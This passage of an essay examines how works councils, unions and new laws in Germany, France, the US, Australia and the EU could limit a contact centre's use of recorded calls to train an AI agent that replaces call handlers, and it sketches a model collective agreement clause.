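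The fund's rules would also need careful wording, because a fund that pays only people who are dismissed could pay nothing even if 200 jobs went. If 60% of the staff leave each year and the centre stops replacing them, it will be down to 100 call handlers in about 14 months without dismissing anyone.

Ajunwa's most ambitious proposal is to tax companies that automate and put the money into an international fund. The fund would provide a guaranteed income for displaced workers, including those whom no employer ever recorded. She admits that political support would be hard to find.

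If workers are owed payment mainly because of the harm to them, severance is the best of the four forms of payment, perhaps with a royalty for those whose calls the engineers single out. But no call handler could obtain either by bargaining alone. The centre does not need any one person's calls, so it can leave a handler who holds out for a better price out of the training set.

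## Works councils, unions and new employment laws

The invented contact centre can do without one call handler's recordings much more easily than without everyone's. A union or works council negotiating for all 300 handlers can therefore ask for things no individual could get, such as a job guarantee or a severance fund.

Collective rights can also apply earlier. Staff representatives can sometimes discuss a plan before management has decided on it, whereas by the time an individual can object under the GDPR, the centre has usually decided. Representatives may also see documents that the centre would never send to 300 people, such as a draft vendor contract. Any agreement they reach covers everyone, including a call handler who would be too nervous to object.

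Representatives can trade away things some employees care about. If the AI agent replaces 200 call handlers, the 100 who expect to stay might prefer a pay rise to a dispute over old transcripts. Former employees, who may have taken about half the recorded calls, have no vote. In the EU, the Workday ruling limits such trades by holding that a works agreement cannot allow processing that the GDPR forbids.

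Representatives also need to hear about a plan early enough to influence it. In many of the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, management consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, which gave them little say in how the software would affect pay or discipline.

### Germany's headset ruling

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer must get the works council's agreement, not just consult it, before introducing or using technical equipment "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council therefore cannot block a system indefinitely, but the employer must wait for an agreement or a decision. These rules only help employees who have elected a council.

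The leading recent case concerned a clothing chain with a parent company in Dublin. The chain gave staff in its German shops headsets that connected everyone wearing one in a shop to the same conversation. One shop had more than 200 employees and was to have about 34 headsets. Its local works council tried to stop their use until it had agreed to them. The company replied that the headsets could not record anything. Employees also took them at random from a pool, and nobody noted who had which.

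In its *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held that the headsets were monitoring equipment. Equipment is "intended" to monitor people if it is objectively capable of collecting information about their behaviour or performance, whatever the employer's purpose. Managers could listen to everyone on a shift at any time, which put staff under constant pressure. Employees could not escape this by taking the headset off, because that would raise the suspicion that they were not working. Allocating the headsets randomly did not make staff anonymous, because a manager could recognise a speaker by voice, by what they said or by checking the rota.

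The local council still lost because the company ran the system centrally from Dublin and the shop had no IT department of its own. The right to agree therefore belonged to the company-wide works council, which had already approved the headsets in 2021. If the contact centre were one of several sites using the same software, colleagues elsewhere might likewise have negotiated for its call handlers.

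#### Whether training on old recordings needs the council's agreement

The centre clearly needed the council's agreement to introduce its recording system. Suppose that agreement allows recording for coaching and does not mention AI, and the engineers now want to train the voice AI agent (use C) on the transcripts. The council would have to argue that the training software is itself monitoring equipment.

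That argument is strong if the software scores the calls. The filter that Pachtrachai and colleagues built rated how politely and clearly each call handler spoke. Applied to the centre's transcripts, it would produce information about the performance of people the centre can identify. Under the headset ruling, it would not matter that the engineers only wanted good examples for the AI agent. It should not matter either that the recordings already exist. In a 1984 case about service technicians' written reports, the same court held that evaluating performance data by computer can trigger the right even if nobody used a machine to collect the data.

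The council's position is weaker if the engineers take a random sample, mask it and do not score anyone. The Federal Labour Court generally gives a council a say only if the employer can link the information to individuals. It makes an exception when pressure on a group reaches each member, as with six to eight people on group piecework, but 300 call handlers are not such a group. The council could answer that colleagues would still recognise some speakers in a masked transcript. No German court appears to have decided whether training a model on old recordings needs the council's agreement.

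Once the AI agent talks to customers by itself, it does not monitor employees unless it also logs how staff handle the calls it passes on. The council has an easier case with the assistance tool (use B), because the tool can record which suggestions each call handler ignores. By contrast, the Hamburg labour court refused in January 2024 to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts.

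The right protects employees' privacy and personal freedom, which limits what a works council can obtain through it. A conciliation committee could order the centre to mask transcripts or hide the scores from managers, but it would probably exceed its powers by banning the AI agent to save 200 jobs.

The same Act gives the council other rights that concern jobs more directly. The employer must tell it about planned technical systems, including AI, early enough to consider its views, and the council can have an outside expert when it has to assess AI. If the centre cut 200 of its 300 jobs, the council could insist on a social plan to compensate the people affected, and a conciliation committee could impose one. But neither the council nor the committee could force the centre to keep the jobs.

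In its *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asked lawmakers to limit section 87(1) no. 6 to cases where an employer actually uses data to monitor staff. The complaint that nearly all office software can monitor someone is reasonable. But under Bitkom's version, the call centre could score every call to choose its training data and have no obligation to the works council under this provision until a manager used the scores.

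### French orders to suspend AI tools

In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult the social and economic committee, which represents staff, before deciding on new technology, measures likely to affect the number of jobs, or ways of monitoring employees. The employer must wait for the committee's opinion but does not need its agreement. Since 2025, judges have suspended several AI tools because employers had not consulted the committee first.

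A court in Nanterre issued the first of these orders on 14 February 2025. The company had begun testing several AI applications and maintained that it only had to inform the committee. The committee sued in June 2024, and the company opened a consultation that September, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*. The dispute was over whether an employer must consult before an experiment or only before it adopts the finished system, as Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal, explains. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the court found the project had gone beyond an experiment and counted as a first implementation, because some of the tools had been running for months.

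In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended a press group's generative AI tools. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first order to treat AI expressly as a "new technology" under the Labour Code. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal also treated AI tools at a specialist media company as new technology, including an in-house assistant that transcribed recordings and suggested headlines. Technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere, and it made no difference that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative (Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026)).

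The Nanterre court's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) is the most useful ruling for call handlers, although it concerned software for managing skills and CVs. CS Group, an IT company with 2,241 employees, was replacing a program called Whoz with two others, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. It argued that nothing was new because Whoz already used AI. The judge accepted that Whoz used AI and found that the new programs did not do substantially more. But only two business units had used Whoz, whereas the new programs would cover everyone, and managers would for the first time use the programs' data in annual appraisals. The judge ordered CS Group to consult the committee and suspend the two programs until it had.

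CS Group therefore had to consult largely because it planned to use the same kind of information about more people and for a new purpose. Call handlers could make the same argument when an employer takes transcripts used for coaching and uses them to train an AI agent, even if the recording software does not change.

Employers do not have to consult works councils about every AI tool. On 10 February 2026 a Paris court decided that Microsoft's Copilot 365 was not a major project at one company, and that consultation would in any case have been premature during an experiment, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*. The works council had based its case on a major change to working conditions, not on new technology.

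A French contact centre would clearly have to consult its committee before its AI agent took real calls, but it is less clear whether it must do so before engineers train the agent. The centre would cite the Copilot decision and call the training an experiment. The committee could reply that management has already decided to replace employees when it pays engineers to build an AI agent from their recorded calls, and that the law requires consultation before that decision. The committee's argument is stronger if a business plan already includes the savings, but the suspensions so far have concerned tools that staff were using or about to use.

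The penalties are also modest. CS Group faced €500 a day for each of two orders, starting a month after it received them and lasting at most 90 days, for a maximum of €90,000. On the earlier figures for the invented centre, the AI agent would save about €11,000 a day after running costs, enough to cover that maximum in a little over a week. A court could impose a heavier penalty on a company that ignored the first one. Once the committee has given its opinion, or its deadline has passed (usually one month, or two if it consults an expert), the centre can go ahead even if every member was against it.

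### The duty to bargain in the United States

American employers must bargain only if a union represents their staff, and unions represent about 6% of private-sector employees. The National Labor Relations Act requires these employers to bargain over wages, hours and other working conditions. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that working conditions include hidden cameras at work. A union could therefore probably insist on bargaining over new software that records calls or keystrokes.

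The union would find it harder to insist on bargaining over use C, because the centre already records every call. Management would say that copying old files to an engineer's computer changes nobody's working conditions. The union would have to argue that answering calls has become a different job now that each call also helps to build the worker's replacement. This is close to De Stefano's argument about a double shift. The Board does not appear to have ruled on this question.

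Whether an employer must bargain over the decision to automate is a separate question, and two Supreme Court cases suggest different answers. In 1964 the Court required a manufacturer to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with contractors doing the same work in the same plant. In 1981 it held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over ending a contract with a nursing home for purely economic reasons, although it did have to bargain over the effects on staff. The AI agent looks more like the contractors, since customers keep calling the same company about the same problems. But the centre would present the switch to AI as a change in how it runs the business, and a union could not be confident of winning.

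The union could at least demand talks on the effects, such as severance pay, transfers and retraining, and ask for information relevant to those talks. It could ask how many calls the engineers used and how much the centre expects to save in wages. The answers might be more useful than the talks themselves, because outsiders usually lack this evidence.

Bargaining does not oblige either side to agree. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may normally carry out its last offer. Many contracts also already give management a broad right to introduce technology.

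Staff without a union cannot demand any of this. Federal law does bar employers from punishing employees who protest together about their working conditions, with or without a union, but employers do not have to answer them. The petition that more than 1,800 people at Meta signed would probably be protected.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls. But staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

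The union says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission (Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*). In August the bank reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs and confirmed that it had been wrong to consider them unnecessary (Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The employees could keep their jobs or take a voluntary exit payment, but the union says they had by then spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills (Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*).

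The bank conceded before the Commission had decided anything, so the case set no legal precedent. The union disputed whether the voice bot worked, and its published account does not mention whose calls the bot had learned from. If calls had really fallen, the union's case would have been much weaker. The dispute does show that a union that hears from members across a call centre can tell that the bank's figures are wrong, when one call handler would know only that their own shift was busy.

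Soon after this success, other staff faced a further round of redundancies, which the union called "savage", according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

### What unions have negotiated

No published agreement in telecoms, banking or contact centres appears to forbid an employer from training AI on its call recordings, though such a clause may exist. The University of California, Berkeley, has a searchable inventory of technology clauses from more than 175 agreements, drawn from a review of over 500 contracts (DAIR's *Contract Language*). However, Equitable Growth (2026), an American research organisation, points out that nobody has comprehensive figures. The clauses that unions have announced mostly concern how an employer introduces AI.

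In telecoms, the American union CWA agreed a three-year contract with Frontier in California in late 2025. CWA says the contract reduces outsourcing and contains a "structure" for addressing AI tools. At AT&T, the union brought 39 proposals to short negotiations over its Legacy T contract and reached a tentative four-year deal in January 2026 (CWA 2026). Members then approved the contract by a large majority, and it creates a joint committee to discuss AI's possible impact on them (NABET-CWA's *CWA Legacy T Members Ratify New Contract With AT&T*). This is better than having no forum, but a committee that only discusses AI can't stop AT&T from going ahead with it.

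At Verizon, the union negotiated an extension for wireless network staff until August 2030. CWA District 1's *2026 Summary of Agreement in Principle Between CWA and Verizon* (2026) lists wage rises of 17.62% over the period and a committee on bringing contracted work back in-house, but nothing on AI. Contact-centre software is changing quickly, so four years is a long time to go without a clause on AI.

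Unions outside telecoms have won firmer terms. Contracts at Microsoft require the company to notify the union when AI affects its members' work, according to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*. Journalists at the Associated Press won a rule that the agency may use generative AI only with employees' direct involvement and oversight. The agency also may not use AI to dismiss anyone, eliminate a position or cut benefits (Speed Matters' *CWA Chief of Staff delivers AI recommendations to Global Union in Geneva*). A similar ban on job cuts would protect call handlers more than any restriction on data, because it would apply even to an AI agent trained entirely on other companies' calls.

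The closest thing to a limit on AI training is at the podcast *Snap Judgment*, where, according to CWA, staff negotiated intellectual property rights that include protection against transfers of their work to AI models. The Hollywood screenwriters' 2023 agreement with the studios left the question of training open, and their union only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was prohibited.

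Call-centre unions have long negotiated limits on monitoring, some of which would hinder AI training. An interview published by Canada's DeGroote School of Business mentions one agreement that forbids keyword searches to track calls, and others that stop some managers from using performance data to discipline people. The ban on keyword searches would make it harder to sort an archive by topic, though an employer would say that sorting calls for engineers doesn't count as tracking calls.

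The most ambitious text is a draft model agreement by Britain's Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose members include telecoms staff. As Cantwell-Corn (2026) describes it in *CWU and AI*, an employer could not buy or deploy a "high-risk" AI system without the agreement of a joint committee with equal numbers from each side. The draft also requires a risk assessment and gives workers collective data rights. The union's advisers asked, among other things, what would happen if the committee deadlocked and whether sitting on it would compromise the union's independence. The draft remains a negotiating position, and no employer has been named as accepting it.

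In the table, a dash means that the published description mentions no such term.

| Agreement | What it covers | Employees' say | Jobs | Pay linked to AI | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, California | AI tools | A "structure" for addressing them | Less outsourcing | – | – |
| AT&T Legacy T | AI's impact on members | Joint committee for discussion | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | AI that affects members' work | Notice to the union | – | – | – |
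| Associated Press | Generative AI | Direct involvement and oversight | No dismissals, lost positions or benefit cuts through AI | – | – |
| CWU model (a draft) | High-risk AI systems | Veto through a joint committee | – | A fair share of the benefits, including pay | Risk assessment |

A union can usually enforce such terms through arbitration, even if the contract doesn't provide for a separate audit. Journalists at Politico did so after the company introduced AI tools without following the agreed safeguards, and CWA reports that they won. But everyone in a newsroom can see an AI tool that editors use, whereas call handlers would not notice engineers copying 3,000 transcripts, so a clause about training needs to include a way to detect such copying.

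### A clause for the invented centre

The headset case offers a convenient format. The clothing chain had a general agreement on IT systems and added an annex for each new one. The contact centre could do the same, with a short agreement on interaction records and an annex for every system trained on them. The agreement would have to settle at least these points:

- **Records.** "Recordings" is too narrow, because the centre could say that a transcript is something else. The clause should also cover chat logs, quality scores and anything made from them, such as a playbook. It can extend to anonymised transcripts too, which the GDPR does not.
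- **Uses.** Coaching (use A) can continue as before. The assistance tool might need an annex, while the voice AI agent and the transfer to a vendor (use D) should each need a separate agreement. Otherwise the centre could build B and later turn it into C.
- **Old calls.** The parties have to decide what happens to the two million existing transcripts. They may agree to delete most of them, but they cannot agree to make an incompatible use lawful.
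- **Timing and deadlock.** The centre should need approval before engineers copy any calls, since fine-tuning may take only hours or days. If the two sides disagree, somebody has to decide, and a neutral chair is the obvious choice.
- **Selection.** Engineers will want the best calls, so they will rank people. The clause should say who may see the ranking and forbid its use in appraisals or redundancies.
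- **Jobs.** With so many people leaving each year, a minimum number of posts, say 250 for three years, would protect more than a promise of no compulsory redundancies.
- **Money.** If the number of posts may fall, the clause should fix the severance payments in advance and say whether they also go to people who leave voluntarily.
- **Audit.** The centre should keep a list of the files used to train each version, and an expert chosen by the employees' side should be able to check it. The vendor's contract has to allow the same.
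- **Breach.** A small daily fine would not deter a company saving €11,000 a day. A duty to withdraw the model until engineers have retrained it without the disputed calls would hurt more.

Each call handler keeps the right to object under the GDPR, whatever the agreement says. If an outsourcing company employs the call handlers, it may not be able to promise much in such an agreement, because its client may control the recordings and decide whether to automate. In that case, the union would need the client to sign too.

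The centre would want something in return for accepting the whole list. The call handlers' strongest offer is their cooperation. Handlers who trust the agreement could record calls specifically for training and explain how they solved a problem, which an engineer cannot learn from an old transcript. The handlers' bargaining position will weaken as ready-made AI agents improve, so they would do better to negotiate now.

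### Laws passed and proposed

Legislation could cover employees who have no union, but most new rules concern software that manages people, not AI agents that take over their work.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the **Platform Work Directive** into national law. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery services, and would apply to a contact centre only if the centre allocated calls to home workers in that way. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while people are not working or offering to work. But a customer call is hardly a private conversation, and the directive has no rule on training AI. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives about new monitoring systems, which might give the representatives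 an early warning.

In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 to ask the European Commission for new rules on algorithmic management in all workplaces, since the Parliament cannot start legislation itself. The rules would restrict automated decisions on hiring and firing and give workers more say over such systems. The Commission replied in March 2026. As Carolan reports them, the proposals would cover the software that scores call handlers, but they do not obviously cover training a model on the calls.

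The Commission planned to draft the Quality Jobs Act in the last quarter of 2026. In May it told Carolan only that the act "may include" algorithmic management. Even if it does, the act would cover reusing staff data to train AI only if the Commission went beyond what the Parliament asked for. A right to consultation whenever an employer uses staff data to develop AI would be a fairly small addition, and it would help employees in countries without strong works councils.

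California's governor signed several bills in the autumn of 2026. One requires large businesses to give customers timely access to a human during business hours. Another requires a human to review and corroborate an AI system's decision to discipline or dismiss someone, and a third bans AI surveillance that recognises emotions (CWA). If the call centre were in California, the first could save some of the 300 jobs, because the centre could not hand every call to the AI agent. As the union describes them, none of the three restricts what data a company may use to train AI.

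**Bills in Congress.** The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which has sponsors from both parties, contains similar provisions on access to a human and would also require companies to give notice before they move call-centre work abroad. The No Robot Bosses Act would extend protection against automated dismissal nationwide. Neither bill is aimed at the reuse of recordings. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

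The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, recommends a less direct approach. It calls on Congress to make it easier to form unions and bargain, through bills such as the PRO Act, because unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against job losses. Call handlers could then write their own rule on training data, but only after forming a union and negotiating a contract. That can take years, and most people in the business stay for less than two years.

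Canada's telecoms unions have asked for direct limits on the use of AI. An alliance representing about 32,000 workers told a parliamentary committee on 30 April 2026 that employers were using AI to monitor staff and to disguise the accents of overseas call handlers (CFJC Today's *Telecom workers call for restrictions over use of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

De Stefano proposes a rule that would cover the contact centre's plan. Employers could not reuse data collected for monitoring, quality control or security to train AI without strong safeguards and "worker power over the decision". They would also have to bargain before introducing such a system and while developing it. Bargaining during development matters because a model can change a great deal after the first agreement. The rule would be simpler to apply than the compatibility test because nobody would have to weigh five factors.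 It would also cover American employers, who are not subject to such a test. An employer could still avoid the rule by buying an AI agent trained on another company's calls, unless the law also required the seller to show where those calls came from.
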